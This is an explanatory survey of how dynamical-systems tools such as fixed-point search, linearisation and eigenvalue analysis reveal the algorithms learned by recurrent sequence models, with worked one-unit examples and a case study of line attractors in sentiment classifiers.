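# How far dynamical-systems analysis reveals the algorithms learned by neural sequence models

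## Sequence models as dynamical systems, and what counts as finding their algorithm

A sequence model is a neural network that reads its input piece by piece, such as the words of a review or the symbols of a string, and gives outputs that depend on what came earlier. The classic kind, the recurrent neural network (RNN), does this with a hidden state: a vector of numbers that carries information from one step to the next. At every step the same function takes the current hidden state and the current input and returns the next hidden state:

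h_t = F(h_{t−1}, x_t)

Here h_t is the hidden state after step t, x_t is the input at that step, and F is the update map. In the simplest RNN, F multiplies the old state and the input each by its own matrix of learned weights, adds the two results and a constant vector, and applies a squashing function to each component of the sum.

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs on the training examples are right, but it doesn't specify how the network should compute them. A network can therefore do its task perfectly while nobody, including the people who trained it, knows what procedure it follows. The equation above also defines a dynamical system, and mathematicians have a well-developed vocabulary for describing where the state of such a system settles, drifts or cycles. Researchers hope to use this vocabulary to identify the algorithm that a trained network has learned.

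*The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026), a survey of neural architectures, classifies models as dynamical if they have an evolving state, and as static if they map each input directly to an output and keep nothing afterwards. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, are hard to classify this way because they carry no state from one position to the next in training, but when they generate text they keep a growing cache of earlier positions, which works as an external state.

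### Fixed points, attractors and bifurcations

Textbook dynamics mostly concerns autonomous systems, which run without input and apply the same map at every step. A network in use is input-driven, meaning that the input x_t changes from step to step, and so does the map applied to the hidden state. Analysts usually hold the input constant first, find where the state goes under that one map, and consider changing inputs afterwards.

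A network with a single unit can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Take the update h_t = tanh(2h_{t−1} + x_t), where tanh squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and set the input to zero. A *fixed point* is a hidden state that the update map leaves unchanged while the input stays constant. This network has three, at 0 and at roughly 0.957 and −0.957. A state that starts at 0.01 roughly doubles at each step at first and ends up at about 0.957, while one that starts at −0.01 ends up at about −0.957. The outer two fixed points are *attractors* (an attractor is a set of states towards which nearby states move and on which they remain). The states that move towards a given attractor make up its *basin of attraction*, and here 0 separates the two basins.

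The *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the update map at a given state, quantifies this. Near a fixed point, it turns a small deviation at one step into the deviation at the next. With one unit, it is the slope of the map, which is 2 at the ridge and about 0.17 at the bottom of each bowl, so a deviation doubles at every step near 0 and shrinks about sixfold near ±0.957. With many units, the effect depends on direction. Along certain directions, the Jacobian simply multiplies a deviation by a factor λ, called an *eigenvalue*. After n steps the factor is λⁿ, so eigenvalues close to 1 are important for memory. At 0.5 a deviation halves every step, at 0.99 it takes 69 steps to halve, and at exactly 1 it stays the same. A complex eigenvalue adds rotation. If the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues, is below 1, all small deviations die out and the fixed point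 is stable. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) gives the usual classification of RNN fixed points into stable points, unstable points and saddle points. Near a saddle point, the state approaches along some directions and leaves along others.

A *slow point* is a hidden state that the update map changes very little. Slow or fixed points can also form a line, called a *line attractor*, which is like a trough with a flat floor. The state falls in from the sides but stays wherever it is along the length, so its position can store a running total. A system can also keep moving around a *limit cycle*, a closed loop of states that it repeats and returns to after a small push.

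A *bifurcation* is a qualitative change in the set of attractors as an input or a parameter varies. In the one-unit network, as the constant input rises slowly from zero, the lower bowl gets shallower and the ridge moves towards it. At an input of about 0.533 the two merge and disappear, leaving only the upper attractor. Bifurcations can also happen while a network learns. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (1995), trained a network with two recurrent units and tracked its attracting fixed points for one input symbol. There was one until a bifurcation in epoch 59 left two. A third was present from epoch 138 until it vanished, together with a saddle, in epoch 322.

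### What changes when the input changes

A network's fixed points depend on its input. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak trained a network to produce sine waves at 51 different frequencies, with a constant input specifying which one. They found a separate fixed point at the centre of each oscillation, and none of these points existed without the input.

When inputs vary freely, "attractor" needs a new definition. Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020), in *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, treat an input sequence as a sequence of different maps and define the echo index as the number of stable responses the network has to that sequence. An index of one means, roughly, that the network's initial state eventually stops affecting its response. Some tasks need a higher index. A network that adds numbers modulo N has to respond to the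 same inputs in N different ways, depending on the initial value. The index can change with the input even when the weights are fixed, and large enough inputs reduce it to one. In the one-unit network, for example, a strong constant input leaves only one attractor, so the stored bit is lost.

If the inputs come from a finite alphabet, there is one map per symbol, each map is an autonomous system, and the input string only decides the order in which they act. Tiňo and colleagues analysed their networks this way. The simplification is useful, but studying each map separately can miss behaviour that appears when they are combined. Ashwin and Ceni (2023), in *Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions*, construct two maps that have one attracting fixed point each but whose composition has infinitely many. A network built from these maps would have many stable responses to the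 string ABABAB that studying A alone or B alone would not reveal. The example is contrived (one of its ingredients oscillates infinitely often near zero). Ashwin and Ceni also prove that, under some conditions on the maps, if every symbol repeats often enough for the state to get close to an attractor before the symbol changes, then following the attractors of the separate maps gives a lower bound on the number of stable responses. Ordinary text doesn't repeat its symbols like that, so the separate maps are a place to start, but their attractors don't fully describe how a network responds to text.

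### Where the approach comes from

The idea that a network computes by settling goes back to the attractor networks of the early 1980s. In a Hopfield network, as Al Mubasher and Awad describe it, the connections are symmetric and updates never increase the network's energy function, so the state must come to rest at one of a finite set of fixed points, which are the network's memories. A network started from a corrupted pattern settles into the nearest stored one. The designer built this mechanism in, so nobody had to discover it.

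In the early 1990s researchers took up the reverse problem of extracting an algorithm from a trained network. They trained RNNs on formal languages, grouped the hidden states into clusters, and read off a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them on each input symbol. *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation* (Casey, 1996) gave this extraction a theoretical basis. According to Tiňo and colleagues, Casey proved that a network that works in the presence of noise must have an attractor wherever the automaton has a loop.

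Sussillo and Barak then developed a method that did not require the task to be a formal language. They numerically searched trained networks of up to 1,000 units for fixed and slow points, and used the Jacobian at each point to approximate the nearby dynamics. Most later work on trained RNNs builds on that paper.

### What counts as an algorithm

Here, an algorithm is a short description of states and update rules that reproduces the model's behaviour. It has to be short because the weights also reproduce the behaviour exactly, but they don't explain it. One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had three input channels carrying occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and three outputs that each had to show the sign of the last pulse on the matching channel. The network had a thousand units, but its algorithm is eight memory states and a rule for flipping one bit at a time, which is a much shorter description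 than the weights.

It is easy to fool oneself about the states. In *Fool's Gold* (1993), Kolen imagines a dot on a spinning wheel, observed at regular intervals. The observer writes "l" when the dot is on the left and "r" when it is on the right. The sequences collected from wheels of many speeds form a context-free language that no finite automaton can recognize. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead, the language becomes context-sensitive, a harder class, even though the wheel has not changed. Kolen concludes that the way the observer divides up the states determines what kind of machine appears. He also recalls a definition from automata theory that should constrain this division, in which two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for all possible future inputs. No finite set of observations can establish that, so claims to have found an algorithm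 come in degrees. Four tests, ordered from weakest to strongest, help to sort these claims.

A proposed structure describes a network if it fits the hidden states that the network visits, but this rules out little. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* cites earlier work as showing that networks trained on the same task share the same arrangement of fixed points even where their weights differ widely. But *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports networks that solve a standard decision task differently. These networks had unstable fixed points with rotation around them, but did not use them, at least directly, to remember the accumulated input. Other networks in the study held discrete memories without any fixed-point attractors. An accurate list of fixed points would not have shown how these networks stored information. Obst and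 Boedecker (2013), in *Guided Self-Organization of Input-Driven Recurrent Neural Networks*, make the related observation that networks with fixed random recurrent weights hold information about recent input in transient activity rather than in attractors.

One test of a recovered mechanism is whether it can replace the network in simulation. Sussillo and Barak tried this with a 100-unit network that outputs the average of the last two pulses it received. They replaced the network's dynamics with linear approximations around 2,000 slow points, using at each moment the approximation for the nearest point. When a new pulse arrives, the network must move the previous value into the older slot and write the new value into the free one. The simulation matched the network with mean squared errors of 0.074 for the move and 0.0067 for the write. These correspond to typical errors of about 0.27 and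 0.08 on pulses that ran roughly between −1 and 1, so the simulation reproduced the write well but the move only loosely. The result supports the claim that linear approximation works in this network, but the simulation did not run the two-slot rule, which is what one would call the algorithm.

An intervention tests a proposed mechanism by changing the identified part and checking whether the behaviour changes as predicted. In the three-channel network, Sussillo and Barak suspected that saddles controlled the switches between memories. For one switch, they increased the size of the input pulse from 0 to 1 in small steps. The state passed closer and closer to the saddle and finally crossed to the other memory. This is good evidence, though slightly indirect, because they varied the input rather than the hidden state itself. In the one-unit network, the equivalent prediction is that a single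 pulse flips the stored bit from negative to positive if it exceeds 1.915, the size that puts the state exactly on the ridge.

**Extrapolation.** The mechanism predicts behaviour outside the training range. Tiňo and colleagues trained a two-unit network on a machine with four states, A to D, in which the symbol *b* moves the machine to the next state and *a* leaves it where it is. The training strings contained at most five *a*'s in a row, and the network reproduced all of them. Yet under *a* it had only two attractors, one for A and one for D. The hidden states for B and C lay close to the border between the two basins, where the network's state stays near a saddle for a while before moving toward one of the attractors. Five steps were too few for this movement to affect the output. The outputs were still right after eight *a*'s in state B and ten in state C, but went wrong after more. A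 network with three units formed all four attractors and generalised correctly. The attractor count explains why the smaller network had to fail eventually, but the researchers had to run the network to find the lengths at which it failed. An automaton extracted from this network using short strings could have been entirely correct without revealing that the network fails on longer ones.

Intervention is still necessary after successful extrapolation, because a rule of thumb can predict a model's errors on long inputs without correctly describing anything inside the model.

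### Three meanings of "longer"

Much of the interest in these mechanisms concerns length generalisation, which is correct behaviour on input sequences longer than any seen in training. "Longer" can mean three things that place different demands on a network, but the literature often does not distinguish them.

It can mean more input symbols. Every extra symbol applies another map to the state, and errors too small to see in one step can add up. This happens in the one-unit network when it stores a negative bit and receives repeated inputs of 0.6, each far below the 1.915 that a single pulse needs to flip the bit. If the input stops after eleven of them, the state returns to −0.957. A twelfth pushes the state over the ridge, and the bit flips. Someone who tested only runs of up to ten inputs would have concluded that the memory was robust.

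It can also mean a longer delay with no input, during which the network only has to keep what it has stored. The one-unit network passes at any length because its state sits on an attractor. Sussillo and Barak's averaging network fails because it stored its two values on a surface made mostly of slow points, which looked fixed over a normal trial of about 30 seconds. When they ran it for 1,000 seconds, the state drifted along the surface under the influence of two true fixed points. They did not consider this a defect, because few realistic tasks require infinite memory and the training may have required only slow points. Still, a network can handle any number of pulses at the usual spacing and lose its stored values during one long gap.

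The last meaning is more internal iterations on the same input. Some models apply their update map repeatedly before they answer. Looped transformers, for example, pass the input through the same block of layers several times. Equilibrium models take this to the limit and define the internal state as the solution of z = F(z, x), a fixed point for the given input x. Since the correct answer stays the same, extra iterations should improve the model's answer or leave it unchanged. They leave it unchanged if the state has reached a stable fixed point, but if the model reads its answer from a state that is still changing, they can turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

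## Finding fixed points and linearising around them

With one unit, anyone can find the fixed points by plotting the update map and looking for the places where the output equals the input. With hundreds of units there is no such plot, and running the network until it stops moving finds only attractors. Running the dynamics backwards, where that is possible, finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, and a saddle is often what decides between one memory and another. Sussillo and Barak got around this by turning the search into a minimisation problem. In the notation for an update map, the quantity to minimise is

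q(h) = ½‖F(h, x) − h‖²

where ‖F(h, x) − h‖ is the distance the state moves in one step while the input stays at x. At a fixed point q is zero, and at a slow point it is small, whether the point attracts or repels.

### The procedure

1. Hold the input at a constant value and switch off any noise.
2. Run the trained network on ordinary task inputs and pick a random sample of the hidden states it visits.
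3. From each of these states, let an optimiser change h, with the weights frozen, until q stops falling.
4. Keep the end states whose q is below a chosen tolerance.
5. Merge end states that lie very close together, since many starts lead to the same point.
6. Compute the Jacobian at each remaining point and use its eigenvalues to sort the points into attractors, saddles and points that repel in every direction.
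7. Convert each eigenvalue λ into a time constant, τ = −1/ln|λ|.

The time constant is the number of steps in which a deviation shrinks to 1/e of its size, about 37%. An eigenvalue of 0.5 gives a time constant of 1.4 steps, 0.99 gives about 100 and 0.999 about 1,000. Above 1, the time constant is negative, and its size is the number of steps in which a deviation grows by a factor of e. When the eigenvalue is close to 1, a small error in it changes the time constant greatly. For example, if an eigenvalue is 0.998 give or take 0.001, the time constant could be anywhere from 333 to 1,000 steps.

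The result is a linear approximation to the network near each point h*:

h_t − h* ≈ J(h_{t−1} − h*) + B(x_t − x*)

J is the Jacobian, x* is the input, which is held constant, and B is the matrix of derivatives with respect to the input, which describes how strongly a small change in the input moves the state.

### A stored bit, worked by hand

The one-unit network h → tanh(2h + x) is simple enough to analyse on paper. With x = 0, q(h) is ½(tanh(2h) − h)², which is zero at the three fixed points, 0 and about ±0.957. Between 0 and 0.957, q peaks at h = 0.441. Starting from h = 0.2, an optimiser that moves downhill on q ends at 0, whereas the network itself ends at 0.957. The search can therefore find unstable fixed points such as 0.

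The slope at each of these points determines how fast small deviations from it grow or shrink. At 0 the slope is 2, so a small deviation grows by a factor of e every 1.4 steps. At ±0.957 the slope is about 0.17, which gives a time constant of 0.56 steps, so small disturbances die out almost at once.

Suppose the network holds a positive bit, with its state at 0.957, and a pulse of −1 arrives. The next state is tanh(1.915 − 1), or 0.72. With the input back at zero, the state goes to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.96, returning to where it started. A pulse of −2.5 instead takes the state to tanh(1.915 − 2.5), or −0.53, and then it goes to −0.78, −0.92 and −0.95. The bit flips because the pulse carries the state past the unstable fixed point at 0.

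The linear approximation around the upper point gets the second case wrong. There B is 1 − h², about 0.083, so a pulse of −2.5 moves the approximate state down by only 0.21, to 0.75, and from there it returns to 0.957. Switching at each step to the approximation around the nearest fixed point doesn't help much, because the pulse would then have to exceed 11.5 in size to flip the bit, six times the true threshold of 1.915. The approximation is accurate between pulses but poor during a strong one. When Sussillo and Barak replayed their averaging network with linear approximations, they avoided this problem by running the full network during each one-second pulse and switching to the linear systems only afterwards.

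### Choices that change the result

The analyst must first choose an input value to hold constant, because the fixed points depend on it. With x held at 0.6, the one-unit network has a single fixed point, near 0.989, so a search at that value would not reveal that the network can store a bit. Sussillo and Barak held the input at zero for the two tasks with brief pulses, because they were interested in behaviour between pulses. For the sine-wave task, they held it at the actual frequency signal. For text, there is no obvious value to choose, because a new word arrives at every step.

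Noise inside the activation function can also shift a network's fixed points. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) studies networks with this kind of noise and searches for their fixed points once without noise and once with it. The noise-free search stops when the objective falls below 4.9 × 10⁻⁹. The noisy search stops at about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, a threshold set from the noise variance, the number of units and the number of noise samples.

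The tolerance determines which points the search keeps. With x at 0.6, the one-unit network has lost its lower two fixed points, but q still has a local minimum of about 0.00056 at h = −0.741. Sussillo and Barak call such a leftover a ghost. This one would pass a tolerance of 0.001 but not 0.0001. The stricter tolerance would therefore miss why the network needed twelve inputs of 0.6 in a row to flip the bit, which is that the state moves only 0.034 per step near the ghost. The slope of the map at the ghost is exactly 1, because the Jacobian has an eigenvalue of exactly 1 wherever q has a nonzero local minimum.

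Tolerances differ by many orders of magnitude. The software library rnntoolkit uses 10⁻¹² by default. Sussillo and Barak set their optimiser's tolerance to 10⁻³⁰ for the flip-flop and sine-wave networks, and when they wanted slow points they accepted anything from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴. A state with a given q moves √(2q) per step, so at constant speed it would take about 700,000 steps to travel a distance of 1 at q = 10⁻¹², but only 71 at q = 10⁻⁴. A point treated as fixed at the loose tolerance may therefore drift substantially on an input a few times longer than the training ones.

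The choice of starting states limits which fixed points a search can find. For each of two rhythms, *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) starts from the network's average activity and from five copies of it with small random changes. Six starts so close together may be enough to find the fixed point that belongs to each rhythm, but they can't rule out others. Sampling states from real runs covers more of the state space, though it also misses any region that only long inputs reach. It may not work at all in chaotic networks. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues calculated the positions of the fixed points in a standard theoretical model in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks* (2023). They found that the fixed points occupy a different shell of the state space from the one in which the network moves, so every state sampled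 from a run is some distance from every fixed point.

By default, rnntoolkit merges fixed-point solutions closer than 0.001. This is harmless when the points are well separated, but on a line attractor the number of "distinct" points depends mainly on the merging distance and the number of starting states, so the count means very little.

### Three trained networks

Sussillo and Barak applied the search to three networks that run in continuous time. The state's velocity therefore replaces the change per step, and an eigenvalue of 0 in the networks' equations corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 in an update map.

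For the three-channel flip-flop network, which has eight memory states, they started the search from 600 states taken from runs that covered every possible single-bit change, and found 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are attractors, one for each combination of bits. Two have four unstable directions each, and these seem to lead to three memories apiece without serving a useful function. The other sixteen are saddles with one unstable direction. When the network started just off one of these saddles, along its unstable direction, it moved to one of the memories.

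They concluded from this that each memory is an attractor and that an input pulse pushes the state towards a saddle. The saddle attracts the state along 999 directions and repels it along the remaining one, towards the old memory or the new one depending on which side the state arrives. The test with pulses of increasing size supports this account for one transition. The network also has more saddles than it needs. Only twelve pairs of memories differ by a single bit, and some pairs have more than one saddle between them, which does not happen in networks designed to store eight patterns.

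The sine-wave network, with 200 units, is a harder test for linearisation because its state circles at a distance from the fixed points. Sussillo and Barak found two unstable directions, with a pair of complex eigenvalues, and 198 stable ones at each of the 51 fixed points that lie at the centre of an oscillation, so the state spirals outwards in a plane. The imaginary part of the eigenvalues, which gives the speed of rotation, closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases. They also checked the approximation directly and found that the linear term was at least twice as large as the quadratic term, which linearisation drops, along all 51 trajectories.

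The linear approximation around the fixed points explains the wave's frequency but not its height. Pollock (2020) explains in a tutorial, *Linear Analysis of RNN Dynamics*, that a system linearised around an unstable point keeps growing exponentially forever. The network's wave settles at a height of 1, so the nonlinear part of the dynamics must stop the growth.

In the averaging network, the slow points (those with q below 10⁻⁴) form a surface. Each has two eigenvalues near zero, which correspond to neutral directions in continuous time, while deviations in the other 98 directions die out fast. One would expect two neutral directions in a network that has to hold two numbers. The two points that Sussillo and Barak treat as true fixed points had q of around 10⁻²¹, and they concede that even these could be ghosts.

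Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 to this network's recurrent weights left the surface in roughly the same place, but q rose everywhere on it and the output began to drift. The mean squared error rose from about 10⁻⁷ but stayed under 0.01. The search can therefore recover a badly degraded memory surface, so it may also work on networks whose training left them with an imprecise one. It reveals less about the updating rule, because two neutral directions do not show how a new pulse moves the previous value into the older slot.

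### Missed points, and exact search

None of these searches can prove that it has found every fixed point. Katz and Reggia (2016) proposed an early alternative in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*. A directional fiber is a curve in state space along which the one-step change always points along the same line, and an algorithm can follow it from one fixed point to the next. Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) argue in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* that both kinds of numerical method often scale poorly, give only approximate solutions, and aren't designed to find cycles.

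Their own method gives exact answers for one class of networks, those that are piecewise linear. In such a network the only nonlinearity replaces negative numbers by zero:

h_t = A h_{t−1} + W max(h_{t−1}, 0) + b

A and W are weight matrices and b is a constant vector that can include a held input. Each unit is either on (positive) or off. For any given pattern of on and off units the map is linear, so its fixed point comes from solving one set of linear equations:

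h* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹ b

where D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each that is off. It remains to check whether h* has the signs that the pattern assumed. If it does, it is a true fixed point, and otherwise it is only a "virtual" one.

The calculation is quick for a single unit with the update h → 0.5h + max(h, 0) + b. If the unit is on (h > 0), the slope is 1.5 and the solution is h* = −2b. If it is off (h < 0), the slope is 0.5 and the solution is h* = 2b. With b = −1, the solutions are 2 and −2. Both have the sign their case requires, so the network has an unstable fixed point at 2 and a stable one at −2. With b = 1, both have the wrong sign, so the network has no fixed points, which a numerical search could not prove by failing to find any.

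M units have 2^M patterns, so a cycle of k states has about 2^(Mk) combinations to check. SCYFI, a search method by Eisenmann and colleagues, avoids checking them all. It starts from a random pattern and solves the equations. If the solution is virtual, it uses the signs of that solution as the next pattern to try. In two-unit networks, the number of patterns it inspected grew roughly linearly with the length of the cycle. In larger networks built around one known fixed point, growth with network size depended on the eigenvalues, but in reasonable cases it was polynomial or slower.

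Eisenmann and colleagues trained a network on voltage recordings from a rodent's cortical neuron. The network had 20 hidden units and therefore about a million linear regions. SCYFI found a stable cycle of 39 states in it that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. The network changes state at every step of this cycle, so a search for zeros of q would have missed the structure that produces the behaviour.

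The fixed points that SCYFI returns are exact, but the list may be incomplete. The search almost surely finds every fixed point if it restarts often enough, but nobody knows in advance how often that is. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that it finishes in linear time under conditions that make ‖A‖ + ‖W‖ less than 1. This guarantee is weak for anyone studying memory, because under those conditions every step brings any two states closer together, so the network has exactly one fixed point, which can be found by just running the network.

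A complete list is affordable for some networks. Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, study piecewise-linear networks whose recurrent weight matrix has low rank R, which confines the state to an R-dimensional subspace. Each of the N units cuts this subspace with a flat boundary, and N such cuts in R dimensions can produce at most

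C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, R)

regions, where C(N, r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. For 100 units and rank 2 that is 5,051, instead of 2¹⁰⁰. Solving the equations in every one of these regions gives all the fixed points.

Pals and colleagues tried this on a network with 17 fixed points that remembers an angle using an approximate ring of attracting states. Given the same number of matrix inversions, SCYFI generally did not find all of them. They add that SCYFI can in theory be faster in some cases, and that their own method takes too much computation unless the rank is small. Neither method covers networks with tanh units or smooth gates, which include most of the text models that researchers have analysed, so those networks still require the q search, with its uncertainty.

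### Which point to expand around

A second weakness appears when an analyst uses the linear approximations to simulate the network. The search for fixed points does not provide a rule for choosing which point's approximation applies at a given state, so analysts usually choose the nearest point. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, report that errors then build up until the simulated path diverges from the real one. To get usable numbers, they had to restart the approximation from the network's true state at every step, which hides the errors that would accumulate over a long run.

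They repair this by training the approximation together with the network. An additional small network E looks at the current approximate state a_{t−1} and proposes an expansion point e_t = E(a_{t−1}). The approximate state then follows the linear rule around that point:

a_t − e_t = J(e_t)(a_{t−1} − e_t) + B(e_t)(x_t − x*)

J and B are the derivatives of the original network, so the two systems share their weights. The training objective has four terms. Two train the network and its approximation to solve the task, one pushes e_t towards a fixed point, and one pushes a_t towards the true state. After training, the linear system can run through a whole trial without correction. On both synthetic tasks in the study, its error was far lower than the one-step method's.

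The most informative result came from the flip-flop task, on which Smith and colleagues trained a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a kind of RNN with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep. With ordinary training, the GRU learned the familiar solution, with stable points at the eight memories and saddles between them. Joint training produced eight points that were only marginally stable, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, and replaced the saddles with more marginally stable points. The same thing happened when they started joint training from the weights of a GRU that already had the ordinary solution.

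The new network also sorts its inputs differently. Each slow direction of the Jacobian has a matching left eigenvector, called a "selection vector", and the overlap between this vector and an input's effect on the state determines how much of the input enters that direction. At each of the eight points, the overlap was essentially zero except for the three inputs that would flip a bit, so inputs that repeat a bit already in memory leave the state almost unchanged.

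So the repair produces a more readable network that does the same task in another way, rather than explaining the original one. It is unclear whether the new network would remember for as long. An eigenvalue of 0.975 has a time constant of about 40 steps, and the trials lasted 25 steps, so training put little pressure on the network to hold a bit for much longer than a trial. However, in a second task, where the network had to add up one of two noisy signals and ignore the other, joint training left the fixed points essentially unchanged.

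### What the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees

The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies linearising around hyperbolic fixed points, which are those where no eigenvalue of the update map's Jacobian has absolute value exactly 1. If the map is smooth and locally invertible near such a point, a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse turns the nonlinear dynamics there into the linear ones. A fixed point that is an attractor or a saddle in the linear approximation is therefore the same type in the network.

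The theorem doesn't give the size of the neighbourhood in which it holds, so it doesn't help with the pulse of −2.5. It also doesn't guarantee that the linearisation gives the right time constants, because a continuous change of coordinates can stretch distances. The maps h → 0.5h and h → 0.9h are equivalent under such a change, although a deviation shrinks much faster under the first. The justification for the time constants is instead that a smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance.

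The theorem does not apply when an eigenvalue has absolute value 1. An ideal memory needs such an eigenvalue, because a network can hold a running total for ever only if deviations in some direction neither grow nor shrink. The maps h → h − h³, h → h + h³ and h → h all have a fixed point at 0 with slope 1, so they have the same linearisation there. But a small value slowly decays towards 0 under the first map, grows under the second and stays constant under the third.

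The one-unit network shows the same thing if its weight is 1 instead of 2, so that h → tanh(h). The slope at 0 is then exactly 1, which makes the time constant infinite. A stored value of 0.5 falls to about 0.30 after ten steps and 0.12 after a hundred, although the linear approximation predicts that it will stay at 0.5.

Smith and colleagues say that non-hyperbolic points have not caused major trouble in practice, and they suggest that joint training could reduce the problem by favouring networks that linear approximations describe well. Their own flip-flop result counts against this suggestion, since joint training moved its eigenvalues towards 1. An analyst who finds an eigenvalue near 1, as happens in the line attractors of text classifiers, has found a possible memory. The analyst cannot tell from the linearisation how long that memory lasts, but can find out by running the full network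 for longer than the task requires and measuring the drift.

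## Reading an evidence-adding algorithm from text classifiers

An eigenvalue near 1 marks a possible memory, but it doesn't show what the network stores there or how words change it. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, worked out both for networks that label reviews as positive or negative. They trained a vanilla RNN (the simple RNN from the opening section) and three architectures with learned gates: the GRU, the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the update gate RNN. They trained each architecture separately on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 strongly worded film reviews from IMDB, and the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. For each of the twelve combinations of architecture and dataset, they analysed the network that did best on held-out text. Their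 main example is an LSTM trained on Yelp.

These networks read a review one token (roughly a word) at a time and compute their output from the last hidden state alone. The output is a weighted sum of that state's components, and its sign gives the label. The weights are called the readout weights.

### A line of slow points

The researchers ran the LSTM on 1,000 test reviews and collected every hidden state it produced. Two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these states, far fewer than in an untrained network. In the plane of the two main directions, the state starts near the middle for each review and moves in small steps towards one end. Words such as "amazing" push it towards the positive end, words such as "horrible" push it towards the negative end, and neutral words barely move it.

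They then searched for fixed and slow points with the input held at zero and found about 500, spread along a curve. The main direction of the curve matches the readout weights, so the position along it gives the network's running estimate of the review's sentiment. When they started the LSTM from states sampled from test reviews and gave it no input, its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps, so the states it visits in normal use lie close to the curve. Holding the input at zero is reasonable because the vector for the average word differs from zero by less than 0.008, and linearising around that average gave the same results.

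At each point, nearly all the Jacobian's eigenvalues correspond to memories that fade quickly. The slowest to fade has a time constant of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by the end, the first word keeps about 84% of its effect along the slowest direction but only 17% along the next two.

### The direction that reads and the direction that stores

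In the linear approximation, a word x that comes k steps before the end of the review changes the final state by

λ₁ᵏ r₁(ℓ₁ᵀBx) + λ₂ᵏ r₂(ℓ₂ᵀBx) + …

with one term for each eigenvalue λ. Bx is the immediate push that the word gives to the state. The left eigenvector ℓ, the selection vector of the previous section, reads this push: the number ℓᵀBx is how much of it enters that term. The right eigenvector r is the direction in which the network stores the result.

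The storage and reading directions can differ a lot. Consider a two-unit linear system that turns the state (a, b) into (a + b, 0.5b) at every step. Its eigenvalue of 1 has the storage direction (1, 0) and the reading direction (1, 2). A push of (0, 1) is at right angles to the storage direction, yet the state then moves to (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.25) and eventually (2, 0). The stored value, 2, is the dot product of the push with the reading direction. A push of (−2, 1) is larger, but its dot product with the reading direction is zero, so it fades away. The distance a word moves the state is therefore a misleading measure of the word's lasting effect.

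Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that, for the LSTM's slowest eigenvalue, ℓᵀBx is close to zero for neutral words and large for positive and negative words, with opposite signs. They chose these words using a separate bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights regardless of order. The storage direction runs along the line of slow points. Together, these findings imply that the LSTM looks up a number for each word, adds it to a running total, and reports the sign of the total at the end. Results were similar for the other architectures and datasets, although the vanilla RNN trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

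### How well the linear account reproduces the network

Replacing the LSTM with its linear approximation at the nearest slow point gives an error after one step of about 10% of the size of the whole state. Most words hardly change the state, so a model that predicted no change at all might also do well, but the paper does not give that comparison. Over many steps the errors add up, and the linearised network classifies reviews much worse than the LSTM, so it fails the simulation test from the opening section.

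The failure does not refute the adding algorithm. A linear model trained directly on the reviews is only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM, so linear addition can do most of the task, and the failure comes from the approximation. The bag-of-words classifier also comes close, scoring 93.37% on Yelp against 95.05% for the LSTM. On IMDB it scores 88.53%, better than all four recurrent networks. But similar accuracy is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because any two classifiers with these Yelp scores must agree on at least 88% of reviews.

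It is also unclear whether one line is enough. In *A Koopman Approach to Understanding Sequence Neural Models*, Naiman and Azencot (2021) trained a GRU on IMDB and, without looking for fixed points, fitted a single matrix that best maps each hidden state to the next. Four of its eigenvalues exceed 0.99 in magnitude, and they conclude that the attracting set has more than one dimension. This only partly conflicts with the 2019 study, which deliberately set aside its second and third slow directions. Padding may also have raised the count, because a state that stays constant during padding produces eigenvalues near 1 regardless of what it stores. Naiman and Azencot padded reviews with zeros to 1,000 tokens, although fewer than 2% of IMDB reviews reach 800. Another direction in their matrix responds to phrases such as "not bad", which an algorithm that only adds word weights cannot handle.

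### "Not" and "extremely"

In the linear approximation around a slow point, the effects of words simply add, so "not" can't reverse the effect of "good". A small made-up system shows what is missing. Let s be the running total and m a temporary signal that "not" switches on:

s_t = s_{t−1} + v_t(1 − 2m_{t−1})

m_t = 0.8m_{t−1} + n_t

Here v_t is the sentiment of the current word, and n_t is 1 for "not" and 0 for any other word. With v = 1 for "good", the phrase "not good" adds −1 to the total. In "not the the good", the signal m has dropped to 0.64 by the time "good" appears, so "good" adds −0.28. With ten neutral words in between, "good" adds 0.79, which is close to its normal value of 1. The derivative of the total with respect to v is 1 − 2m, so it depends on the hidden state. Linearising at m = 0 with no input removes the product of v and m, and therefore the whole effect of "not".

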